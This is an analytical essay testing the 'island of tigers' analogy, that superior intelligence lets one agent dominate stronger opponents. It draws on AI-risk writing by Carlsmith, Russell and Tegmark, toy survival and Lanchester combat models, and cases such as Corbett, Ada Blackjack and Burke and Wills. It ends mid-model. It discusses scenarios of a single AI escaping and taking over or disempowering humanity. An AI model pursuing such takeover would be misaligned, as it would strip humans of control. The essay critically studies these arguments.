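# Can intelligence alone let one agent dominate many stronger opponents?

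## What is the island of tigers, and what does it claim?

The island of tigers is an informal analogy used in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It has no recognised author or standard wording. In the analogy, one human is on an island with many tigers. The human has no weapons, tools or companions, and no ship is coming. The human is far more intelligent than any tiger, but every tiger is far stronger than the human. The analogy represents a larger dispute about whether greater intelligence alone can let an agent overpower opponents who are stronger and more numerous.

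The story can end in two opposite ways. In one, the human finds a ledge the tigers cannot reach, watches when they hunt and where they drink, and makes a fire, then pit traps, then spears with fire-hardened points. After some months, the human controls where the surviving tigers live. In the other, a tiger kills the human on the first night, before the human has made a fire or a spear, so whatever the human would have worked out by the end of the month makes no difference.

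Both versions start from the same facts about brains and muscles, but they differ in how much time the human gets and, less obviously, in what the human already knows on arrival. Someone who can light a fire without matches almost certainly learned how from someone else. "One clever human" may therefore bring a good deal of cumulative culture, the knowledge that grows over generations as people copy and improve what others did.

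### Tigers and gorillas in the literature

The best-known published arguments like the island of tigers compare whole species. In a video transcript on Big Think, the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technology), says humans have more power on the planet than tigers "because we're smarter than the tigers", not because of larger muscles or sharper claws. He adds that if machines become smarter than us, it is "perfectly plausible" that they would control us. The institute's page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which names no author, makes the same comparison. The institute's archive, *Our content*, dates the page to 14 November 2015.

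Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a standard AI textbook, uses gorillas instead. Emmons, an AI safety researcher, quotes a passage from *Human Compatible* in which Russell writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines.

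Russell poses a question, but retellings often make firmer claims. A Taipei Times (2024) article describes bigger brains as "leading to effective world domination" by a species that was physically inferior but intellectually superior. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that the survival of tigers and gorillas now depends entirely on humans, and warns that smarter AIs may eventually disempower humanity in the same way. It also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

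### The argument in numbered steps

Written out, the reasoning that leads from tigers to AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans dominate the other animals, including much stronger ones.
2. Humans dominate them because humans are more intelligent.
3. Intelligence would do the same for one agent on its own, without allies or tools.
4. It would also do the same for minds above ours, with humans in the position of the animals.
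5. So an AI that was sufficiently smarter than humans would dominate them.

Few people dispute that humans dominate tigers and gorillas, but the claim is less true of animals in general. People have fought rats and mosquitoes for centuries with mixed results. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, notes that human control over other species still has limits.

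The claim that intelligence is the reason is harder to establish because it rests on a single case. The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* discusses a version of an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used against the AI researcher François Chollet: humans are somewhat like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of chimpanzees. The essay calls this "pretty compelling" but objects that it is a sample of one. Humans differ from chimpanzees in several ways, and one comparison cannot show which difference gave humans control. The obvious remedy is to compare other pairs of animals that live side by side and differ in intelligence, such as chimpanzees and leopards.

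Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice was never in the hands of chimpanzees. This is a serious problem for the general claim that the smarter animal wins. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks humans are a special case, but that person must explain what makes humans special and give a reason to think that the gap between a future AI and humans would resemble the gap between humans and chimpanzees rather than the one between chimpanzees and mice.

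### From a species to an individual

The island of tigers differs from related comparisons because it is about a lone agent. Tegmark's remark is about "we humans", and Russell's gorillas lost out to the human lineage. Neither covers how one person would do against one tiger, let alone twenty.

*you are no longer the smartest type*, published in The Free Press, describes a pet rabbit that accidentally bit the writer. The wound needed only ointment and a plaster, but a tiger would have killed the writer, which is why most people keep pets they can physically restrain. Humans can decide the future of tigers as a species, yet any tiger can easily kill an unarmed human. Humans control tigers with fences, rifles, sedatives and laws, and depend on many other people to make and use them. An argument that infers what a single human could do from what humanity did to tigers ignores these tools and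 people.

Carlsmith acknowledges this gap. He writes in a footnote that in many places a chimpanzee would probably do better than one person with no help or schooling. In another, he adds that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and corporations. Pagosa Daily Post's *How Smart Am I, Really?* quotes the neuroscientist and AI researcher Chris Summerfield, from a June 2025 *Nautilus* article, on what would happen if he stranded a person and a chimpanzee on a desert island: "my money is on the chimp surviving longer".

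This is an opinion, not an experimental result. Summerfield thinks humans are not very smart on their own, so he worries about what will happen when AI systems begin to interact. Somebody can therefore reject the lone-agent premise and become more concerned about AI, because the danger then lies in groups of machines. Carlsmith makes a compatible point when he writes that non-human agents can create groups and use technology too. His argument for catastrophe has six premises, none of which requires a single victor. He counts the power that misaligned systems gain "in aggregate", and he says he puts less weight than some other writers on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world.

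The lone-agent premise therefore matters particularly for claims that a single AI, starting with little, could overcome everyone else by thinking. Someone can fear a population of well-equipped AIs without accepting the premise, but a story about one system that escapes and takes over depends on it, unless the story explains where the system gets its tools and helpers.

### Carlsmith's verdict

Carlsmith judges the species argument as a whole to be "suggestive, but far from airtight". The mice are one reason. Another is that people can reasonably debate whether intelligence, even together with accumulated culture and technology, best explains human control. The objection he calls more important is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, while humans will control many aspects of the process that produces AI and can try to shape what the new agents want.

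That last objection is more about whether a smarter AI would dominate, or would do so harmfully, than about whether it could. Tegmark himself notes that babies do well with parents smarter than they are because the parents' goals fit the babies' needs. Carlsmith doesn't rely heavily on human steering either, and says that whether the control will be adequate is a substantially further question.

He takes the danger seriously. When he published the report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He keeps a modest claim from the comparison with animals, that intelligent agents have transformed the planet once, so it is reasonable to expect dramatic effects from building much more capable ones and to wonder how well humans could control them. The comparison seems to support about that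 much. It gives a reason for caution, but a forecast would need other evidence.

### Why the definitions matter

Much of the dispute depends on what "intelligence" means, and a definition can settle it before any evidence is considered. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, another online essay, traces the word to Latin words for choosing between things, and proposes that intelligence is whatever lets an agent choose what happens, even against active opposition. Under this definition, building something more intelligent than all humans is the same as handing control to it, and the essay says openly that "there are no extra argument steps necessary".

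Given that definition, the conclusion is true but empty. Whichever side wins on the island counts as the more intelligent one, even if the tigers eat the human. No outcome could count against the claim that intelligence wins, so the claim doesn't help predict the outcome. It is also uninformative about real systems. Even if an AI surpassed every living scientist and strategist, we couldn't know whether it was "more intelligent" in this sense until somebody had tried to stop it and failed.

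The essay also contains an argument of a better sort, because it could turn out to be false. The writer imagines a five-against-five game like the video game *Dota 2*, in which an average player has a rating of about 2,000 and the best about 14,000. Suppose that every 1,500 points that one player gains triple the odds of that player's team winning. The best player is 12,000 points above the average, or eight such steps, so the odds in an otherwise even game are

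3⁸ = 6,561 to 1.

The game is meant to show that small, consistent advantages in decision-making multiply. But the tripling is the writer's rough guess, and the teams are otherwise evenly matched. On the island, one side is far weaker in everything except thought, and the dispute is over whether skill can make up for that.

More careful writing also slides from thinking well to getting one's way. The Future of Life Institute page with the tiger remark describes a superintelligent AI as "by definition very good at attaining its goals". A reader who accepts that definition has already accepted most of the conclusion. Carlsmith guards against this by using "more intelligent" to mean better at activities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he states that he does not mean "optimization power" or "achieving objectives".

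*Intelligence* is the ability to learn, predict and plan well enough to reach goals in many settings, as distinct from strength, tools, allies or wealth. *Power* is the ability to bring about what one wants when others resist. To *dominate* opponents is to be able to decide what happens to them, whether one treats them well or badly. Because these definitions are separate, intelligence may bring power in some circumstances and not in others, and one can ask which.

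### Does intelligence come in amounts?

The fourth premise ranks humans above animals and future minds above humans on a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such scale exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them into one total. They write that for any model that gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible model will give it a very different score.

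Their emphasis on environments also applies to the island. Humans succeed in a narrow range of places. A person in the deep sea or in interstellar space, they point out, would fail at almost every plan at once. They add that it would be just as unfair to leave a server running a language model in the desert without power and then call the model unintelligent. An island full of hungry tigers may be another place where human abilities count for less than they do at home. The human is better at planning and making things, and the tiger is better at stalking in the dark, but we can't tell from an overall ranking which skill will matter on the first night.

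Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than humans at others, sometimes within a single field. They therefore warn against concluding that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence because it makes a bizarre mistake, or that it has broad ability because it does very well on an IQ test.

Carlsmith anticipates this worry and replies that although which house is better to live in depends on many things, a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. This reply works when one side leads in nearly everything, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of *superintelligence* as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It does not work for a lopsided system, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel think is much more likely.

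But the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence if its defenders say which abilities they mean. Carlsmith does this elsewhere in his report, where he asks about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and military or political strategy. A system could qualify even if it were very bad at folding laundry. Without the single scale, though, defenders have to show how each ability leads to control.

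### Survival, domination and speed

"Would the human win?" combines three questions that may have different answers. The first is whether the human can survive. A person on a ledge the tigers can't reach, with a trickle of fresh water, may live for weeks while the tigers still hunt wherever they like. The second is whether the human can dominate the tigers. This is much harder, because the human must be able to kill them, confine them or drive them off, and must stay able to do it while sleeping, eating and recovering from injuries.

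Every plan on the island also requires *preparation time*, the time an agent needs to turn what it knows into protection, weapons, allies or money. If a spear takes three days to make and the tigers arrive on the second, the human's intelligence doesn't help. A related dispute about AI concerns *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Claims about AI divide in the same way. Saying that a system could evade every attempt to switch it off is a claim about survival, while saying that it could dictate terms to governments is a claim about domination. The second claim doesn't specify whether domination would take a weekend or thirty years.

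## Could one clever human really beat a group of tigers?

The island story can end either way partly because it contains no numbers. Adding invented numbers shows which facts the outcome depends on most, though it can't settle who would win. Real encounters between people and large predators give some idea of whether those facts favour the human.

### A race between danger and preparation

Suppose that the island has N tigers and that each has a chance h of killing the human on any given day. The human survives the day if every tiger fails, which has a probability of (1 − h)^N. Over T days of preparation, the probability is (1 − h)^(NT). When h is small, this is very close to

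survival = exp(−hNT),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

I'll take h to be 1%, a figure invented for illustration.

Five tigers then have a combined chance of about 5% a day of killing the human. If the human needs 30 days to make fire, weapons and a safe place to sleep, the chance of surviving that long is 22%. If three days are enough, it is 86%. With twenty tigers and 30 days, it falls to 0.2%.

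Only the product of the three quantities matters, so halving the preparation time T helps as much as halving the number of tigers. The human can't do much about the number of tigers on the first day, so intelligence helps mainly by shortening T and lowering h. Choosing what to do first can matter more than working quickly. Suppose the human spends one day on the ground and then finds a ledge that cuts the danger to a tenth. The other work still takes 30 days, but the chance of surviving until it is done rises from 22% to 82%.

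How long the work takes also depends on how much the human learned from others before arriving. Lost explorers have suffered from not knowing enough, even when they were clever. Two equally intelligent humans could therefore have T = 3 and T = 30 because one had learned more from others.

Preparation must also reduce the danger permanently. With a 5% risk of death each day, almost nobody would survive a year. To have a 90% chance of surviving a further year among five tigers, the human would have to cut the daily risk to about one 170th of its original level. A good ledge might achieve that if the human could stay on it, but they would have to leave to get water and food.

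We can also picture intelligence as the speed at which the danger falls. If the human keeps learning fast enough to halve the danger every three days, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 80%. If each halving takes 30 days, the chance is about 11%. Both learners would eventually be equally safe, but the slower one would probably die before then.

All of this assumes that the tigers hunt independently and that the danger changes only when the human acts to reduce it, but neither is certain. Tigers might lose interest in an unfamiliar animal, or grow hungrier and bolder as other prey runs out. They can also learn, and a tiger that has caught one human may be more dangerous to the next.

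### Fighting them together or one at a time

Surviving the preparation is not yet domination. Of the ways to achieve that, a fight to the death is the simplest to calculate.

*Discrete Lanchester attrition models* (Hankin, 2024) describes two fleets that sink each other's ships one by one. Each fleet's chance of losing the next ship equals the enemy's share of the ships still afloat. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) covers a more general version in which one side's members can be more effective than the other's.

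Their model fits the island if one side has a single member. Let r be the human's killing rate divided by that of one tiger. When k tigers are attacking together, their combined rate is k, so the next to die is a tiger with probability r/(r + k). The human has to win this contest against all N tigers, then against N − 1, and so on down to the last. For five tigers and r = 5, the chance of winning every round is

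5/10 × 5/9 × 5/8 × 5/7 × 5/6 = 10%.

If the tigers come one at a time, the human faces the easiest of these contests, with a 5/6 chance of winning each fight, but has to win five in a row. The chance of beating all five tigers is (5/6)^5, or about 40%. For N tigers and odds of r to 1 in each fight, it is (r/(r + 1))^N.

| Human's killing rate relative to one tiger's (r) | Five tigers together | Five tigers one at a time |
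|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 161,000 |
| 1 | 0.14% | 3% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 25 | 57% | 82% |

An unarmed human belongs near the top of the table, or above it. Thinking during the fight doesn't change that, so the human has to prepare beforehand, by getting a weapon that raises r or by arranging for the tigers to arrive separately.

Fighting the tigers one at a time greatly improves the human's chances. With five tigers, it helps about as much as tripling the human's killing rate, and with twenty, it helps roughly as much as a tenfold increase if the human is already well armed. At r = 25, the human would beat twenty tigers together about 0.1% of the time, but one after another 46% of the time. The same arithmetic helps explain why a coalition of people can bring down a strong individual whom none of them could beat alone.

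### Lanchester's laws

The fleet model is based on equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. In his original version, each side's strength declines smoothly at a rate proportional to the enemy's numbers. Kearney and Martin give the resulting test, Lanchester's *square law*, for a battle in which everyone can attack everyone: a side's fighting strength is each member's effectiveness multiplied by the square of the side's numbers.

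Under the law, one human beats N tigers only if r is greater than N². Five tigers attack with five times the force of one, and the human also has five times as many opponents to kill, so the human needs an advantage of 25 to break even. If the tigers attack one at a time, the human still has five to kill but faces the force of only one at any moment, so Lanchester's *linear law* applies and r only has to be greater than N. For five tigers, 5 and 25 are therefore useful values of r to try, because the human breaks even at 5 when they attack one at a time and at 25 when they attack together.

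The table doesn't give exactly 50% at either point because smooth equations don't accurately describe an army of one. A single human can't lose 40% of the army and fight on with the rest. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that a very small army can survive in a continuous model simply because it is on the winning side, whereas in a model that advances in separate time steps it might be wiped out even though its allies win.

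Luck also matters when a model counts individual fighters. Kearney and Martin give an example in which six fighters face five opponents who are each twice as effective. Under the square law, the six have a strength of 36 and the five have a strength of 50, so the five always win in the smooth equations. In the random version, the six win about 31% of the time. A single surprising victory, by a human or a tiger, is therefore poor evidence about which side was stronger.

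Even for real armies, the equations are a rough guide. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), researchers have applied them to battles such as Iwo Jima and Kursk, but chance makes combat so uncertain that simulations of particular battles can match the real outcomes poorly. The percentages for the island are even less reliable. Under a different model, facing opponents together would probably still be much worse than facing them separately.

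A fight to the death is also harsher than the problem a human would really face. Hankin's paper is about fleets that surrender as a precaution before they are destroyed, and animals often run away. If the other four tigers fled after the first died, a human with r = 5 would win 50% of the time instead of 10%. A human with a pit trap might not have to fight at all, so the model is most useful for describing the kind of fight a clever person should avoid.

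### Would tigers attack together?

Adult tigers mostly live and hunt alone, apart from mothers with cubs, so the human is more likely to face them one at a time. This doesn't make preparation any safer, because five tigers hunting separately still create five chances a day for something to go wrong. It's also unclear whether tigers crowded onto an island would keep their usual distance from one another.

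Most tigers don't hunt people either. The introduction to *The Chowgarh Tigress*, a story by the hunter Jim Corbett, describes man-eaters as rare tigers, usually ones that old age or wounds have left too weak to catch their normal prey. So h probably varies a lot between tigers, and an island with one man-eater could be more dangerous than one with five healthy tigers and plenty of deer. People usually tell the island story as if every tiger were an enemy from the start, which is a large assumption in the tigers' favour.

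Tigers usually live alone, but Corbett also came across two together. Sporting Classics Daily's *Tiger Tiger in the Night* quotes his account of crawling to within 20 steps of them as they fed. He took the lighter coat of one for a sign of age, aimed carefully and killed it. The other disappeared before he could fire again. He had "made a mistake and shot the cub", and he reckoned that the error led to 15 deaths in the district over the next 12 months. His plan failed against two tigers even though he had surprise, a rifle and long experience.

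### Corbett and the Champawat tigress

Corbett's most famous hunt looks at first like a victory for one clever man. In 1907, he tracked down and shot the Champawat tigress. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tigers at the Gate* puts her death toll at 200 people in Nepal and 235 in India.

Corbett had a lot of help. According to Grand View Outdoors' *Deadliest Predators Ever*, few people came forward when he asked for volunteers to drive the tigress out of cover. The tahsildar, a local official, then promised to overlook unlicensed firearms and supply ammunition, and by midday 298 people had turned up. They spread out along the lower end of the valley while Corbett hid in tall grass at its head. Their gunshots, shouts, pans and drums brought the tigress out, but the tahsildar fired too early and she turned back. Corbett's hurried shot had no effect, and he killed her later in the hunt.

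Corbett tracked the tigress, made the plan and chose where to wait. A factory made his rifle, and hundreds of other people made the noise that moved the tigress. In the fight model, this hunt counts as about 300 humans against one tiger, whereas the island has one human against a group of tigers.

His skill still mattered. SSAA, an Australian shooters' association, says that would-be hunters of man-eaters often became prey themselves. Those hunters had guns too, so comparing Corbett with them isolates ability better than comparing him with the tiger does. But that ability included more than thought. The introduction to Corbett's *Man-Eaters of Kumaon* (1944) credits hunters like him with noticing small signs and drawing the right conclusions from them, but also with physical strength, patience and courage. He also needed luck and company. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he once used up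 the cartridges in his rifle while facing a man-eater and had to borrow from a companion.

### Ada Blackjack among the polar bears

Ada Blackjack's story is closer to the island because she ended up alone. She was an Iñupiaq seamstress who went to Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, with four men in September 1921. In January 1923, three of them left across the sea ice to get help, and nobody saw them again. The fourth, Lorne Knight, was too ill to work. Blackjack hunted, trapped and chopped wood for both of them until he died in June, then lived alone for about two months until a ship arrived in August.

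Dartmouth Library's *The diary of Ada Blackjack, sole survivor of the Wrangel Island expedition* says that Blackjack began the trip without hunting experience or training and taught herself nearly everything beyond sewing. In *The Story of Ada Blackjack*, Blackjack (1924) recalled that her fox traps stayed empty for weeks. When she saw tracks around one, she suspected she had buried it under too much snow. She left it uncovered, and the next morning it held a fox.

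Blackjack (1923) wrote in *Ada Blackjack Diary* that she first fired Knight's rifle on 25 May. She hit the target twice in five shots, which she called "good enought for me for first time shooting with rifle". In June she made a board to rest the rifle on, and on the 27th she killed her first seal with one shot. The next day, a polar bear and a cub came to her tent.

In a later statement, she said the bears were about fifteen feet away. She reasoned that a slightly wounded bear would come after her, so she fired over their heads. They ran a short distance and looked back, and she fired five more shots, after which they left. A few days later, she put up four poles with seats on top to watch the surroundings through field glasses. All of this lowered h. She also drove the bears away without a fight, which someone with a month's practice might well have lost.

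She survived among the bears but didn't dominate them. On 6 July, she was on her way to collect a seal she had shot when she saw a bear. She ran back to her tent and watched from the platform as the bears ate the seal. One night in August, another bear came to the camp and emptied a can of blubber.

She kept herself safe largely through her own thinking, under terrible conditions. But she also had the expedition's rifle, shotguns, ammunition, field glasses, tent and traps, and a map one of the men had left of his trap line. She opened the last box of biscuits on 20 August, the day of her final diary entry. She also knew how to sew skins and make boots, and Dartmouth Library presents an Indigenous view that ancestral knowledge of hunting and making things got her home. That seems to conflict with the claim that she taught herself nearly everything, but they could both be partly right, because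 a person can grow up with useful knowledge of a way of life without ever having fired a gun.

Her survival is only weak evidence of how dangerous the bears were. At the invented rate of 5% a day, a person would last 58 days about 6% of the time. Either she was lucky or, more plausibly, the danger was lower than that, at least for someone with a gun. We can't tell which from one survivor, especially since people remember her because she survived.

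### Killing big cats with spears

Corbett and Blackjack both had weapons that no lone person could make, but someone on the island could cut a wooden spear from a branch. *First direct evidence of lion hunting* (Russo, Milks and colleagues, 2023) re-examines a cave lion skeleton about 48,000 years old from Siegsdorf, Germany, and concludes that Neanderthals killed the animal with a wooden spear.

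The main evidence is a hole in the inner part of a rib. It shows no healing, is larger and deeper than the tooth marks of big carnivores, and resembles damage from wooden spears in experiments. In a digital reconstruction, the spear enters through the left side of the abdomen and travels about 66 centimetres before hitting the rib. The statistical comparison is weak on its own, with a cross-checked classification rate of 45%, but the shape and depth of the wound also suggest a spear.

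The angle makes little sense for a standing lion. Russo and colleagues think the lion was probably lying down, and that hunters could have approached it from behind while it rested. Alternatively, earlier blows may have already injured it. It was also an old male with badly worn teeth. Either way, the hunters seem to have avoided an even fight, and intelligence can help hunters do this by choosing the right animal and the right moment.

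The skeleton doesn't show how many hunters there were, which matters most for the island. Russo and colleagues cite Indigenous South American hunters who killed jaguars with wooden thrusting spears, so humans can kill a big cat this way. They also describe ritual lion hunts among the Maasai of East Africa, but the Maasai hunt in groups with metal spears. *Earliest evidence of Neanderthal multifunctional bone tool production from cave lion* calls direct evidence of contact between early humans and big cats "exceedingly rare", so there are few other finds to compare.

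The spear was not necessarily the hunter's own idea, either. Russo and colleagues note that wooden spears have been found from as early as the warm period roughly 400,000 years ago, long before the Siegsdorf lion died. *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior* dates the well-known spears from Schöningen, also in Germany, to about 200,000 years ago, rather than the 300,000 or 400,000 estimated earlier, and connects them with hunters who worked together. A Neanderthal who stabbed a sleeping lion probably chose the moment personally, but had learned about spears, and perhaps about lions, from others.

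A modern castaway who knew all this could copy the method but would have to repeat it for every tiger on the island. To have a 90% chance of killing five tigers in their sleep, the castaway would need to keep the risk of a fatal mistake to about 1 in 48 per attempt. For twenty tigers, the risk could be no higher than about 1 in 190.

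## Why do humans, and not tigers or chimpanzees, control the planet?

Nearly everyone who overcame a large predator in these cases relied on something that other people had invented. This complicates the premise that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. People usually explain human control of the planet in one of three ways: an individual human brain solves problems much better than any other animal's, human culture accumulates over generations, or humans cooperate in very large groups, even with strangers.

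All three explanations can be partly right, but they have different implications for a human alone on the island. If our species' power comes mostly from the brain, the human still has most of it. If it comes mostly from culture, the human has only what one person can remember. If it comes mostly from cooperation, the human has almost none of it.

### Does the smarter animal usually win?

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* compares chimpanzees with leopards. Chimpanzees are smarter, but leopards still kill them, and chimpanzees don't reshape their surroundings to make themselves safe. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no pattern of smarter animals controlling their local ecosystem or wiping out the less intelligent animals that threaten them.

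Intelligence can still help an animal survive without giving it control over its predators. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) cites evidence that bird species with relatively larger brains have lower death rates in the wild.

Sometimes the simpler animal wins. Frogs and toads eat beetle larvae, but the larvae of *Epomis* ground beetles eat only amphibians. Wizen and Gasith (2011), in *An Unprecedented Role Reversal*, put one larva in a container with one young amphibian, usually a toad or frog, 382 times. The larva won every time. In 70% of the trials, it first waved its antennae and jaws, which drew the amphibian in to attack. The larva then dodged the tongue and clamped its hooked jaws onto the amphibian's skin, often around the mouth. Seven amphibians gulped the larva and spat it out. One toad swallowed a larva and brought it up alive about two hours later, and the larva then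 ate the toad.

The amphibians lost because they snap at small moving things and avoid large ones, a habit that normally serves them well. The larva's lure came from natural selection over many generations, not from reasoning. Wizen and Gasith didn't measure either animal's intelligence, and the one-litre containers left the amphibians little room to move away. Still, the trials show how a simple opponent can beat a more complex one by exploiting a single predictable response. The larvae don't dominate amphibians, though, and depend on them for food.

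A comment on the chimpanzee essay gives another reason to doubt that the smarter side always takes control. It describes the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals want something worth V. A "hawk" fights for it and risks losing C through injury, while a "dove" gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. If C is greater than V, the population settles at a stable mixture in which the share of hawks is V/C. If V is 2 and C is 10, only 20% are hawks, and most contests end without a fight.

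The comment adds that "stupid can beat smart", because a rational opponent will yield to a rival who has visibly committed to fighting. A clever animal could commit first, so this hardly makes stupidity an advantage. But the game helps explain why rivals in nature often tolerate each other.

### The threshold view

The essay's own explanation is that humans dominate because they crossed a qualitative threshold, not because the smarter animal generally wins. This fits the cases well, since humans control gorillas, which haven't crossed it, while chimpanzees don't control mice because neither species has.

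Drawing the line just below humans could easily fit any set of cases, though, so it matters what defines that line. Commenters on the essay suggest weapons better than any animal's, shelter and stored food, or groups too large for everyone to know each other. The essay's writer favours the ability to pass on, preserve and build up knowledge, which language makes possible.

The timing of human success suggests that its main cause can grow without a change in the brain. Klotz dates *Homo sapiens* to roughly 300,000 years ago and puts the population 70,000 years ago at perhaps a few hundred thousand. It is now more than eight billion, a more than ten-thousandfold increase. Most of the growth in human power came in the last 10,000 years or so, and individual brains can't have improved nearly enough in that time to account for it.

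One comment quotes the writer David Chapman's claim that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That goes too far, since Neanderthals could kill cave lions. Another commenter points out that early modern humans already depended on methods of cooking and grinding food that they had to learn from each other. The difference between humans and chimpanzees may therefore be very old, even though most of its effects came late.

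### What happens to clever people without local knowledge?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the best-known case for culture. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, quotes him attributing human adaptability to "our unique ability to learn from others, not to our raw brainpower". Much of his evidence comes from cases of lost explorers who starved in places where local people thrived. Both groups had the same kind of brain, so a difference in brains can't explain why only the explorers starved.

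One of Henrich's cases is John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find the North-West Passage. Kay's (2018) review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* lists food for several years, fuel, insulation, desalinators and a good library among the expedition's supplies. After ice trapped the expedition, Franklin and 128 officers and crew died in a region where Indigenous people had lived for thousands of years. The comparison isn't quite fair, because so many men in one place needed far more food than a small hunting camp. But they also didn't know how the local people hunted, built and dressed.

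A rainforest ought to suit a primate better than the Arctic does, but in 1854 a party of 27 experienced Americans was nearly wiped out in the forest of Darien, in Panama. When their fishhook broke, they couldn't make another that worked. They poisoned themselves by eating plants and animals, including a toad, and then lived on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six died before a British survey team with local guides and canoes found the rest. Both the Cuna people and monkeys lived well in the same forest.

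### Burke and Wills

In the lecture *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) used the Burke and Wills expedition to question whether intelligence explains how humans spread into so many habitats. The expedition left Melbourne in August 1860 with 27 camels and orders to cross Australia from south to north. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, had no experience of exploration, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*. He left some men at a depot on Cooper Creek and went on with William John Wills, John King and Charles Gray. They got close to the north coast in February 1861 and turned back, and Gray died on the return journey.

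The other three reached the depot on the evening of 21 April, about nine hours after the men there had given up waiting and left. They dug up a month's supplies. Burke decided to make for a cattle station at Mount Hopeless instead of following the depot party. King later told a Royal Commission what happened next, and his account appears in Wills's journals and letters, which his father published in 1862.

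The Yandruwandha people gave Burke, Wills and King fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern that looks like clover. Burke and Wills went to the Yandruwandha camp to ask where nardoo grew. They ate as much as they wanted but couldn't make anybody understand the question. King eventually found the plant by chance. At first, the men boiled the seeds because they had no way to pound them, but then found a grinding stone in an empty hut.

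They also drove away the people who could have taught them. When a man ran off with an oilcloth, Burke fired over his head. That night, a group came back with cooked fish in nets. Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to shoot. King did, and the group ran off. King explained that Burke was afraid that if he was too friendly, the visitors would always be at the camp. Soon afterwards, a cooking fire destroyed the men's hut and nearly everything in it.

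By the time the explorers decided to live with the Yandruwandha, the group had moved on. The men gathered nardoo every day and grew weaker. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* describes how the Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash. Each step made the food less toxic. The explorers made the cakes without all of these steps. Because nardoo filled their stomachs, they had little warning that it was harming them. *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, from the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens, quotes Wills's diary, where he wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant", except for the weakness. He and Burke died around the end of June.

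King then followed the Yandruwandha's footprints to their camp. They tried several times to send him away, but he shot birds for them and tended a woman's sore arm, and they came to treat him as one of themselves. A relief party found him alive on 15 September.

Accounts differ over what killed the other two. The National Museum of Australia says they ate nardoo raw, but King described boiling and pounding it. The Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens says they "probably" died of beriberi, the disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1, and that proper preparation only partly neutralises the enzyme. The Yandruwandha also ate many other things. The National Library of Australia's *Inland adventures* gives starvation as the cause and reports that historians generally also blame Burke's poor leadership and lack of bush knowledge.

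So the deaths can't be attributed to missing cultural knowledge as clearly as Henrich's argument requires, because the men were already exhausted and had been unlucky before they ground any seed. But Wills was a skilled bushman, surveyor and astronomer, and his general ability didn't save him. King survived because people who already knew the recipe fed him, not because he had mastered it himself, so his case is evidence for the importance of cooperation at least as much as of culture.

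Explorers who die also make better stories than those who survive, so we can't use a book of such cases to estimate how often clever newcomers fail. Ada Blackjack survived, although she had other people's traps and guns.

### Why thinking harder may not help

Nardoo is hard for a clever individual to learn to eat safely, because it does its harm slowly and seems fine in the meantime. Bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, poses a similar problem. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that leaching and toasting can make it edible, but that even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A sensible newcomer who skipped a tedious step would notice no immediate difference and might conclude that the step was a superstition.

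People can follow such recipes without knowing why they work. Traditional cooks in the Americas added wood ash to maize, which releases a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra. When interviewers asked about it, the cooks said it was just their custom. When many people try small variations and copy whoever seems to be doing well, they can, over generations, arrive at a method that none of them could have designed. *The human life history* paper makes the strong claim that fairly weak intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, can produce adaptations "far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent".

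This works only if people copy well enough to keep what they have. A simple model shows why small differences in copying can have large effects. Suppose that each generation retains a fraction r of the knowledge K that it inherits, improves what it retains by a fraction g, and adds a fixed amount a of its own:

next K = r(1 + g)K + a.

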